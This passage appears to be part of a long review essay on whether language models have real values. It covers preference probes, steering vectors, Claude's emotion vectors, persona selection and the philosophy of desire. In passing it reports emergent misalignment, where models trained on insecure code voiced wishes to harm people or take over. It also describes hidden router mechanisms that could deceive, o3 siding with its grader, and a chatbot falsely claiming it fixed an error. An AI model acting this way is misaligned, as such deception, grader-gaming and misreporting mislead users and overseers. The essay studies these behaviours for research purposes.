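
Under the evil persona, the scores computed from Gemma's activations were higher for harmful requests. The scores from a text encoder given the same conversations, including the evil prompt, did not reverse. This suggests that the preference vector captures more than a description of the conversation.

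The table makes the evidence look broader than it is. The gap between harmful and harmless reversed cleanly only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the end of an answer. At the end of the request, and in Qwen at either point, the gap shrank but did not reverse. The text encoder is also not always this steady, because an instruction to lie reversed its scores for true and false statements.

The probe's score also followed smaller changes of persona in both models. In one test, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character love or hate something, such as talks about AI. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the sentence had the largest score change in the expected direction in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. In another test, they wrote in the prompt that the model loved or hated cheese, and used a maths problem about cheese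 as the task. The change in the probe's score correlated with the change in the model's choices at 0.86.

Even so, a model could represent "this character likes cheese" as a fact about the character without using it to choose. To test this, the researchers steered Gemma by adding the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of another. Over 150 pairs of tasks, the probability that Gemma chose the task with the added vector was about 99%. When they reversed the signs, the probability that it chose that same task was about 1%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

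These changes were small, at 6% of the average size of an activation. Steering only one of the two tasks had a weaker effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one task's value could reliably make Gemma avoid it, but raising the value helped only a little, perhaps because Gemma already rated most harmless tasks highly. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints matter less than the size of the swing between them.

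### Transfer from one persona to another

Gilg and colleagues applied a probe trained on the Assistant to activations recorded under an evil persona, and its predictions correlated with that persona's utilities at +0.24. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, it should have predicted the evil persona's utilities no better than the Assistant's own utilities did, and those correlated with the evil persona's at −0.15.

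They tested seven personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian, and trained a probe on each. When applied to each of the other personas, every probe predicted better than the similarity between the two personas' utilities would suggest, in all 42 pairings.

The probes transferred only partially between personas. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, and each probe's errors were biased towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation for a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. Each probe seems to pick up both something the personas share and something specific to one of them.

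Steering carried over to the other personas more completely than prediction did. The Assistant's preference vector moved the choices of the other six personas from about 5% to about 95% on average. A strong enough push can determine a choice even if the direction is only roughly right for that persona, which could explain why steering worked well despite the weak predictions.

Six of the seven personas came from prompts, and the seventh, the Assistant, was the model with no prompt. Personas created by further training gave mixed results. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the ordinary model beat the same kind of baseline for all 11 trained characters. But when the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 at predicting the Assistant's. Each probe worked well on its own persona (0.94 and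 0.71), so both personas' preferences could be read, but along different directions.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic started from emotions instead of choices in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave a vector for each emotion, such as "blissful" or "hostile".

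The researchers then asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activation along the "blissful" vector while Claude read about each activity had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

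Next the researchers steered half the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised their ratings by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity evenly matched with another would win 77% of the time after "blissful" steering and 15% after "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the more closely a vector had tracked Claude's preferences, the more it shifted them (r = 0.85).

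That last result supports realism most, because if these vectors merely accompanied preference, there would be no reason for the strength of the correlation to predict the effect of an intervention. However, the steering vectors added were large, at half the average size of an activation, and were applied across several layers. They may also have changed how the model interpreted the options. Adding hostility to "format data into tables" could make the task itself seem hostile, and the model would then avoid it because of a steady dislike of hostile tasks, without any change in its values.

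Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one. The vectors tracked whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text. For example, when a user claimed to feel great after taking Tylenol, raising the dose from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg increased activity along the "terrified" vector, especially just before Claude's reply, so the vector reflected the situation rather than the user's stated mood.

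The researchers then trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character showed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The classifier picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers think that if Claude's character does have a lasting emotional state, the model either stores it in a form that a linear probe would miss or recovers it from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant.

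This is more of a problem for realism about moods than for realism about values. A value has to last, but it doesn't have to be active all the time, just as Janet can still want a mango while she is asleep. In a language model, the lasting part could be the network's connection strengths, which stay the same between conversations and produce the relevant activity whenever a choice comes up.

### Preference, approval or compliance

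The task a helpful chatbot prefers is usually also one that the user would approve of and that the instructions call for, so a vector that tracks one of these properties will tend to track the others. The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones in both models, although nobody had trained it to. In Gemma the gap was about 1.9 standard deviations, so a random true statement would outscore a random false one about 91% of the time if the scores follow bell curves. The vector may therefore encode something broader than preference, such as whatever the current character would endorse.

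Gilg and colleagues argue against the possibility that the vector simply increases compliance with the persona prompt. If it did, strengthening it should push the evil persona towards harmful tasks, whichever task they steered. Instead, the persona chose whichever task they steered towards, including helpful ones. Steering also worked almost as well when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier message. The probe's original training involved no persona prompt, so the probe could not have learned to represent compliance with one there.

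These replies deal with compliance in that narrow sense. The researchers accept that the replies don't rule out every explanation based on following instructions, or on how much a task stands out. Adding the vector to a task's tokens might mark that task as "the one to do now", which would control the choice between two tasks very effectively without making either seem better.

Similar experiments on a smaller model make the worry about approval more concrete. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of how well things are likely to go from here. The researchers wrote conversations in which a player had to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and received +1 or −1 each time. Once the player had worked out the rule, the researchers compared Qwen3-8B's activations just after the words that satisfied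 it with those just before. The difference between the two is the value axis.

The axis behaves like confidence. On maths problems, steering the model up the axis made it less likely to stop and change course, and more likely to say that its answer would be right. Steering it down had the opposite effects. But when Jiang and colleagues applied steering to one option in a list from the user, the model did not pick that option more often. It picked the option about 38% of the time with almost no steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction.

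The researchers also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". After training, the copies chose their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The preferred word also ranked above the alternatives on the axis more often when it appeared in the model's own answer (36% of the time, up from 21%), but hardly more often when it appeared in the user's list. So the training changed how confident the model was after choosing the word, but hardly changed how valuable the word looked beforehand. The confidence also affected other work, as copies that had to use their preferred word to name things in a program wrote fewer explanatory comments.

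Jiang and colleagues found a different direction, the "boundary axis", by comparing the paragraph that first earned a +1 with the one the player wrote next, after receiving the +1. Steering an option along this axis did affect the model's choices, raising the rate at which it picked that option from 37.7% to 44.1%. They interpret the axis as encoding how good something is, meaning how likely the user is to approve of it.

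The effect is small, but it shows that the preference vector could represent approval. One could test this by finding both the preference vector and the boundary axis in the same model, then having a user object to a task the model normally chooses. If the model still chose the task, and the preference vector's reading stayed high while the boundary axis's reading fell, the two directions would be distinct.

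### Valence that leaves no trace in the text

Steering can also affect a choice through the words a model writes. A model under "hostile" steering may describe a place as menacing, then avoid it because of that description. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They built a *valence* vector, which runs from bad to good, by taking the average activation for passages about contentment, relief, serenity and absorption in a task, and subtracting the average for passages about distress, dread, frustration and weariness.

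An unsteered model wrote short descriptions of visits to two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The researchers then had the model process the same text again, steering it only during the passages about one zone. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it writes later ones. The steering therefore changed the stored results but none of the words. Finally, the researchers switched the steering off and tested which zone the model would continue in.

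They measured the difference between the log probabilities of the two zones' names, so zero means both are equally likely and 1 means the steered zone is about 2.7 times as likely. In five of the seven models, more positive steering made the steered zone more attractive, and more negative steering made it less attractive. When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed. Random directions had much weaker effects, as did directions for large versus small, fast versus slow and indoors versus outdoors. Most of the models could still repeat the first passage about a zone word for word, so steering hadn't simply disrupted their memory of the text.

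Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a robust effect, even though the preference vector controlled its choices almost completely. Evidently, a direction derived from stories about feelings doesn't necessarily steer a model's choices as well as one derived from choices.

Berg and Kaiser then rewrote the visits so that a woman called Maya made them instead of the model. Steering Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had. It also moved the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The models seem to have stored the valence as a fact about the zone and used it regardless of who was choosing. This is closer to judging that a place is good than to wanting to go there, just as someone can know that a restaurant is excellent without feeling like going.

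The researchers also found when the effect appears during training, using OLMo-2-32B, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages. The effect was small in the *base model*, which had only learned to predict text, and was still small after training on examples of good answers. It reached nearly its full size after *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. The valence vector hardly changed over these stages. Preference training seems to have connected an existing representation to choice, as if the engineer had connected the unused totals in the second device to the part that picks.

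Some of this may be because the base model, which has had no training in answering requests, did not treat the final question as a choice between the zones. Descriptions that sounded pleasant or unpleasant also had little effect on its choices, as this explanation would predict.

In a last experiment, Berg and Kaiser let OLMo act on its own state. They told it that they had applied an "adjustment", without explaining what it was, and let it write under the steering. They then offered it one tool that applied the adjustment and another that cleared it. OLMo cleared full-strength negative steering on about 35% of turns and half-strength negative steering on about 21%, but positive steering on only 4–5% and random steering on about 7%. It did not reliably give itself positive steering.

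This is more like wanting than anything Zhou and Ackerman found, because the model took a step to end a state instead of just ranking it low. But this time the model had access to its own words, so it may have detected that its text was gloomy or poor and cleared the adjustment to do a better job.

### Whether models normally use these directions

Even if pushing a model's activity along a direction changes its choices, its ordinary choices may not depend on that direction. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from every token's activation, so that nothing could vary along it, and asked Gemma to choose again. It made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs, which suggests that its ordinary choices may not depend on the vector. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving between about 75% and 96% the same.

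They think the most likely explanation is that Gemma spreads the information behind a choice over many directions, so it can do without one of them. They also say that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, but that would not easily explain why removing random directions had a larger effect. They don't claim that the preference vector is the only direction that carries preferences. After removing it, they trained new probes that still predicted utilities for similar tasks but failed on new topics.

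Two imaginary devices show why the removal result is hard to interpret. The first stores each option's number in two places and picks the option with the highest total. Erasing one set of numbers changes none of its choices, but adding enough to an option's number in either set makes that option win. The second chooses from a look-up table but has a spare socket through which an engineer can override it. The socket normally carries no signal, so removing it also changes none of the device's choices, but a signal sent through it controls every choice. The numbers in the first device are real values, whereas the socket is only a way to interfere with the second.

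Copying activity that a model produced itself is a better test of what controls its choices than adding artificial activity. Gilg and colleagues ran Gemma on a pair of tasks, took its activations at the marker that closes the user's message, and pasted them into a run with the same two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the choice in 57% of cases, so the model's ordinary activity at that marker carries something that controls its choice. In a smaller set of cases, the reversal rate fell from about 84% to 31% when the second run involved two unrelated tasks, so the activations seem to carry more than an instruction to pick the first or second option. But because pasting replaces the entire activation, the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from the preference vector.

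Qwen is a clearer case of a model whose utilities could be read but whose choices could hardly be steered. At the layer where Gilg and colleagues could read utilities best, the probe's predictions correlated with them at 0.95, but steering moved the model's choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Steering up to 40 times harder never moved them by more than 17 points. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. The researchers also note that Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, and that steering a single layer tends to work less well in such networks. The method may therefore be at fault, but this evidence doesn't show that the probe's direction in Qwen causes its choices.

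Steering is often unreliable in other ways. It can work on average but do nothing, or backfire, in particular cases, and some behaviours hardly respond to it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using one version of Llama 2. For each question, Braun took the difference between the model's activations for an answer that showed the behaviour and its activations for one that didn't. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed the same way across questions.

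An example with activations of two numbers shows why. If the difference is (1, 0) for one question and (0.8, 0.6) for another, their average is (0.9, 0.3), which points nearly the same way as both. If the second difference is (−0.8, 0.6) instead, the average is (0.1, 0.3), which points more than 70 degrees away from each. A single direction is a poor summary of the behaviour in that case, and Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line can't capture how the model represents what researchers are trying to change.

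Unreliable steering is weak evidence against a real internal value, because a model might store its preferences in a curved or scattered form that controls its choices but has no single direction to push. To look for such a form, researchers could remove every direction that helps predict the model's preferences, not just the best one, and, in a separate run, the same number of random directions. If removing the predictive directions made the model's choices erratic, left its understanding of the tasks intact, and did more damage than removing the random ones, the model would have been using the removed activity to make its choices.

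## Whether the values belong to the model, the character or the conversation, 2024 to 2026

The preference probe scored harmless requests higher when Gemma played the Assistant, but scored harmful ones higher when it played Damien Kross, a cruel character. So whether Gemma prefers harmless tasks depends on whether "Gemma" means the network, the character it is playing or a particular conversation.

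Every value needs a *bearer*, something that has it. If a husband wants to leave a party and his wife wants to stay, each has consistent desires, but anyone who mistook them for one person would think that person's desires conflicted. Pooling a language model's answers from different conversations can cause the same mistake, because individually consistent rankings can combine into a circular preference, as the committee members' rankings did.

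People seldom have this problem, because a human body normally has one character and one memory. In a language model, the network's connection strengths are the same in every conversation, but the character can change with the prompt, and the record of what has been said usually belongs to a single conversation.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the character a chatbot plays is the best guide to how it behaves. In *pre-training*, the first phase of training, a network learns to predict how documents continue. One of their examples is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, the network has to keep track of what each of them wants. Marks and colleagues think it learns to simulate a vast range of characters in this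 way. *Post-training*, which turns the network into a chatbot, then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. In their view, it may be a mistake to say that the network wants something, but it is as reasonable to discuss what the Assistant wants as what David wants.

In the formal version of *The Persona Selection Model*, the pre-trained network has a probability distribution over the characters that the Assistant might be. Each training example raises the probability of characters who would have given that answer. Suppose there is initially a 98% chance that the Assistant is helpful and a 2% chance that it is malicious. A helpful programmer leaves a security hole 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so half the time. One example of insecure code raises the probability of malice from 2% to about 51%, and a second raises it to 98%. But if the user asks for insecure code,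 both supply it about equally often, and the probability stays at 2%.

Experiments fit both halves of this example. Training models to write insecure code has made them express a desire to harm people or take over the world, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. When the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, the models did not become broadly misaligned. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states. The names have no logical connection to the number of states, but someone who used them would probably have lived in the 19th century.

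Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared a model's internal activity before and after training that caused emergent misalignment. They found several patterns linked to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the misalignment most strongly. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues also describe an "Assistant Axis" that other researchers found in several models. The axis exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Steering a model away from the Assistant end can make it seem to forget that it is an AI.

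These findings are better evidence than the human-sounding things that chatbots write. A Claude model running a vending business once told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer. That could be copying, whereas the toxic persona feature connects the characters in ordinary documents to the Assistant's behaviour. Marks and colleagues caution that the patterns a network keeps from pre-training may also be the easiest to interpret. If so, the evidence makes networks seem to reuse more from pre-training than they do.

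According to the persona selection model, post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and each conversation narrows that range further. For example, a prompt with many examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests can get it to obey another, because the examples are strong evidence that this particular Assistant obeys. A value might therefore belong to nearly every version of the Assistant, or only to the version that appears in one conversation.

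### What might lie behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. They describe a range of possibilities, including these:

| Picture | What else has goals | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing, because the network is a neutral engine that runs the character | Yes, apart from faults in the simulation |
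| Router | Perhaps a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play | No |
| Actor | Another humanlike character, who is playing the Assistant | Only if the actor never distorts the part |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, whose goals may be alien | No |

In this picture, the Assistant is a mask worn by a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. Marks and colleagues compare the shoggoth to an actor who could, if he wanted, have Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. In the operating system picture, the network doesn't use the Assistant to pursue goals of its own, just as the laws of physics don't use people to pursue goals.

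The router, a mechanism that switches between characters, is the strangest case for anyone trying to identify what holds the values. If developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged, the network might learn to estimate how bored a user is and switch characters whenever boredom seems likely. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. A system could also deceive people without any of its characters lying. If developers train a chatbot to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the network might normally play Alice, who knows about them, but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever someone asks about them. Bob would then sincerely deny knowing about them. A realist who examined only Alice's and Bob's preferences would miss the router.

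One experiment tested whether preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised to flip a coin and set one of two tasks depending on the result. Heads meant a probability question, which the model likes, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favoured the result that led to the preferred task. The base model, which had no post-training, typically gave each result about a 50% chance.

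This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the network only predicts text, since the next task doesn't affect how a real coin lands. But several of the other pictures can explain it. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences itself, or it may have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. A defender of the operating system picture could say that the Assistant's traits may also influence everything the network writes.

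Repeating the experiment with a prompt that made the Assistant cruel would help separate these explanations. If the coin then favoured the harmful task, its result would depend on the character in play. If it still favoured the harmless task, the preference would come from something that persists when the character changes, but the result would not show whether this was a goal of the network or a leftover trait of the usual Assistant.

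Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most goals to belong to characters. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities that a network already has, and reusing a simulated character is easier than developing a new kind of agent. But networks with no knowledge of human text can learn superhuman Go through reinforcement learning, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a character. The evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed, and longer post-training gives a network more opportunity to develop something new. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided with its grader more as reinforcement learning went on. A new drive outside any character could explain that, but so could a shift towards a familiar kind of character, the student who cares only about grades.

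### Desire as the best explanation of behaviour

Whether the Assistant or the network wants anything also depends on what wanting requires. In *What does it mean to have a mind?*, the Substack writer pauldfr distinguishes three senses of wanting. Something has "as-if" wants if it helps to describe the thing as wanting something, as when we say a car doesn't want to start. It has functional wants if it contains identifiable states that carry information and help explain its behaviour. It has conscious wants if being in those states feels like something.

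*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies interpretationism, the view associated with Dennett and Davidson, to language models. On this view, a system has desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well, whatever its internal states are. Lederman and Mahowald hold that a good explanation must be accurate and make predictions in many situations, and that those predictions must be easy to work out. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to use but predicts almost nothing, because nobody can tell when an apple will want to fall except by watching it. "She wants coffee" predicts that she will buy a cup, stop after a few, and perhaps want another tomorrow. The early chatbot ELIZA fails the test even if it fools someone for an hour, because treating it as a look-up table predicts its mistakes better.

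Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist could reasonably conclude that modern language models have beliefs and desires. If a model reads that Lu is a professor of French history, it may go on to say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A complete explanation would involve the training data and an enormous number of connection strengths. We can predict much of the same behaviour far more easily by saying that the model believes Lu is a professor. They think better tools for examining networks won't change this, just as neuroscience hasn't stopped people from explaining each other's behaviour in terms of desires.

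For their other argument, Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure and describe that person under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. A photocopy of a book about Shakespeare refers to him because the book's author did, but no author had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone only if whoever introduces it intends it to. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take the example as some evidence that language models have intentions.

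Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also hold that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but they conclude that what language models write has no literal meaning, because the models can't plausibly have those intentions. The Robespierre example can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the name refers to him. Even if it does, the intention behind it need only last for a few sentences, so it would not show that the model has a value, which would have to explain many different choices.

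In a comment on pauldfr's essay, Simon Goldstein objected to calling desires "as-if" states under interpretationism. Goldstein and Lederman hold a view they call *objective interpretationism*, on which desires exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of behaviour. Goldstein compares desires to tectonic plates. Whether there are any plates likewise depends on whether the best geological theory includes them, and nobody considers plates a mere way of talking. On this view desires are as real as the plates, and they don't require structured internal representations.

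The comparison is a good answer to the charge that interpretationists only pretend that desires exist. But plates explain earthquakes because they push against each other. If desires explain choices in the same way, changing a desire should change the choices. A theory's success doesn't guarantee that there is anything to change. Ana's purchases fit a utility function perfectly, but only moving money between her envelopes would change what she buys.

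### Representation and action together

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out that nearly every theory of belief and desire combines internal representations with dispositions to act, so they look for both.

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence of representations in language models. In one study, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They could then use probes to determine from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they removed from the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model played those games as well as the others. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments in which changing a model's internal states changed its output.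 These results fit several theories of representation, including ones that require an internal state to carry information, to affect behaviour or to share the structure of what it represents.

The evidence about action is less clear. Language models can adjust their strategy in games with other players. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the other role. More recent systems can write and test software over many steps, and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such a system wants the program to work and believes a certain file contains the error.

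Goldstein and Levinstein see three difficulties. The user supplies the goal, the system usually starts each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour comes from a mixture of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. The first seems the least serious. An employee can want a project to succeed even though her manager chose it, provided she then pursues it in ways nobody specified. The other two matter more, because a value should last and should settle at least some conflicts.

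They consider instability the most serious threat. A small change in wording can make a model behave quite differently, which makes it hard to see one goal behind everything it does. One reply is that each session is a different agent. One agent may want to win at chess and have no interest in poetry, while another wants to write a good poem. Another reply is that one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce different behaviour in different sessions. The second reply is easier to test. Researchers could change what a model believes would please users, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether its behaviour changed across many kinds of session.

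Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence inconclusive. They expect that theories requiring internal representations will eventually be easier to apply to language models, because researchers can examine everything inside a network, while evidence from its behaviour is still limited.

### Quasi-desires and conversations

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids the question of what real desire requires by describing chatbots as having *quasi-desires*. A system has a quasi-desire for something if its behaviour can be appropriately interpreted as that of a system that desires it. Interpretationists define desire itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. Someone who thinks that desire requires consciousness can therefore agree that a chatbot has a quasi-desire to be helpful, and can use that to predict what it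 will do.

The term "quasi-desire" works well as long as people remember that it leaves open whether a model has real desires. People can easily move from saying that language models have quasi-desires to saying that they have only quasi-desires, which is a further claim and needs its own argument. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to say whether a model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. That seems right for anyone deciding whether a chatbot's desires matter morally, though the question is less pressing for a programmer who only needs to know whether the chatbot is trying to write code for Windows or Linux.

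Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-desires. Congdon lists four candidates: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" of the model, and a *thread*. The hardware is an awkward choice because one machine can serve many conversations at once, and successive replies in one conversation may come from different machines. Chalmers chooses the thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation. Goldstein likewise thinks that each conversation is roughly its own agent, and that it is misguided to look for a single set of desires for a whole model.

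If each conversation is a different agent, some experiments on language models have to be interpreted differently. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, so their utility functions would combine the choices of thousands of agents that each made one choice. The functions could still describe each agent accurately if the agents were nearly identical, and they did predict choices that weren't used to fit them. But an inconsistency between two answers would no longer show that any agent was inconsistent.

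If desires belong to threads, most desires are also very short-lived. A thread that answers one question and ends makes hardly any choices for a value to explain. Giving the bearer of the values a memory can make it last longer. In the simulated town that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, a character's goals last from day to day because they are stored in its own file, not in the language model it runs on.

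The thing that has a desire also need not be where the desire's causes are stored. Identical twins may both love sugar because of the same genes, but each has her own craving. Similarly, the network's connection strengths could explain why every thread prefers harmless tasks, even if each thread has its own preference. A realist can therefore accept Chalmers's view of what has the preferences and still look for their cause in the network.

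### Whether talk of desire outruns the evidence

In the 1970s several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky to use signs, changed his mind after videotapes showed that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare that episode with research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers. They think both fields attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

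The comparison with early ape studies is a fair warning about single transcripts. A chatbot that writes about its secret plan may be continuing a familiar kind of story. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Its training seems unlikely to have given it that goal, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. The warning applies less to experiments with the kind of controls the ape studies needed, such as steering with random vectors or giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs.

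Even a well-controlled experiment may show less than its description suggests. pauldfr notes that if a model has learned the concept of stress and is playing a role, it is not very surprising that activating the concept makes it act stressed. Neuroscientists, by contrast, have discovered things that people would not have predicted from everyday psychology, such as that some people with brain damage can find their way around by sight while reporting that they see nothing. By this standard, Berg and Kaiser's experiment is more informative than most, because steering changed which of two places with meaningless names a model preferred, even though the text stayed the same.

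Another doubt arises because observers can't infer an agent's goals without knowing its beliefs, or its beliefs without knowing its goals. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it has fixed an error when it hasn't. It may want to be honest but wrongly believe the error is gone, or it may know the error remains and want to seem competent. Under the persona selection model, a third possibility is that it is playing a programmer who would exaggerate.

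*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a limited use of mental terms for language models against two common arguments. One is that a model's impressive behaviour breaks down when the task changes slightly. The other is that the behaviour can be explained by its origins, for example by the fact that the model only learned to predict text. The paper finds that neither argument is decisive. It concludes that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to the models, as long as these terms don't imply anything as demanding as consciousness. Further evidence could overturn that reason.

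The reply to the argument from origins is convincing. A network trained to predict Othello moves came to represent the board, so knowing that a system learned to predict text doesn't settle what it now contains. Breakdowns are better evidence against desires, but how strong that evidence is depends on how widespread they are. People also fail to notice when someone swaps the face they chose for another, and we don't conclude that they want nothing. Still, the paper's conclusion is modest, because it allows us to say that a chatbot wants to help but gives us no reason to expect a state inside it that causes the helping.

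A more direct way to answer the doubts is to treat a belief as a hidden variable, estimate it from some of a model's answers, and check whether it predicts others. Lederman and Mahowald's example of Lu shows how this could work. Suppose a model has no evidence about where Lu teaches. In 60% of conversations it says Harvard, and in 60% it says Lu's office is in Cambridge. If the two answers came from unrelated habits, they would occur together in about 36% of conversations. If both came from a belief the model held in only some conversations, they would occur together in nearly 60%.

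But a model can read its own answers, so after writing "Harvard" it may say "Cambridge" only to stay consistent. Researchers can avoid this by copying each conversation before either question and asking each copy only one of them. If the copies' answers are consistent more often than chance, the belief was already present; otherwise, the model decided only when it answered. The same method would work for values, with one copy choosing between jobs and the other between holidays.

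### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Researchers can't avoid these problems by looking only at a network's internal activity, because an activation is a list of numbers that they can interpret only by relating it to something outside the network. Gilg and colleagues knew that their vector pointed towards preferred tasks because they had trained the probe on the model's choices. If they had reversed the sign of every utility, the same procedure would have produced the opposite vector, which would have fitted the reversed utilities just as well. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise knew which vector was "hostile" because they had derived it from stories about hostility.

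Researchers use behaviour to interpret internal evidence, so some of the uncertainty about the behaviour therefore carries over to that evidence. If the woman at the drinks stall were really a minimiser who liked coffee, a probe trained to predict her choices would find a signal that was high for tea, and a researcher would wrongly call it her liking for tea. The researcher could discover the mistake only by finding out how the rest of her brain used the signal, and would again need behaviour to work out what the other parts did.

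Internal evidence is still useful. People first judged thermometers by whether they rose when things felt hotter, and later used them to show that a metal railing and a wooden bench were the same temperature even though the railing felt colder. A probe can work the same way. Researchers can train it on choices that are easy to interpret, check that steering along its direction changes other choices as expected, and then use it where a model's words are less trustworthy. Goldstein and Levinstein are right that complete access to a network is a great advantage, but only for someone who also has plenty of well-understood behaviour to compare with the network's internal states.

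The behaviour also has to come from whatever is said to have the values. If a probe is trained only on the Assistant's choices, researchers can't tell whether it detects a property of the Assistant or of the network. They could test this by giving the same choices to many characters, in many conversations with each. A preference belongs to the character if it changes with the character, and to the conversation if it differs between conversations with the same character but appears in separate copies of each conversation. A preference that never changes may belong to the network, though it could also be one that all the characters share, as nearly all human characters would rather be warm than freezing.

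Steering with the Assistant's preference vector also changed the other characters' choices, but a state that affects every character's choices need not be a value of the network. The vector may be part of a mechanism that every character uses to choose, while each character's own likes and dislikes determine which options score highly. Changing the vector would then change all the characters' choices even if the network itself had no preference. To find a value of the network itself, researchers would need a state that pushed choices towards the same outcomes whichever character was speaking, and whose removal made all the characters stop favouring those outcomes.
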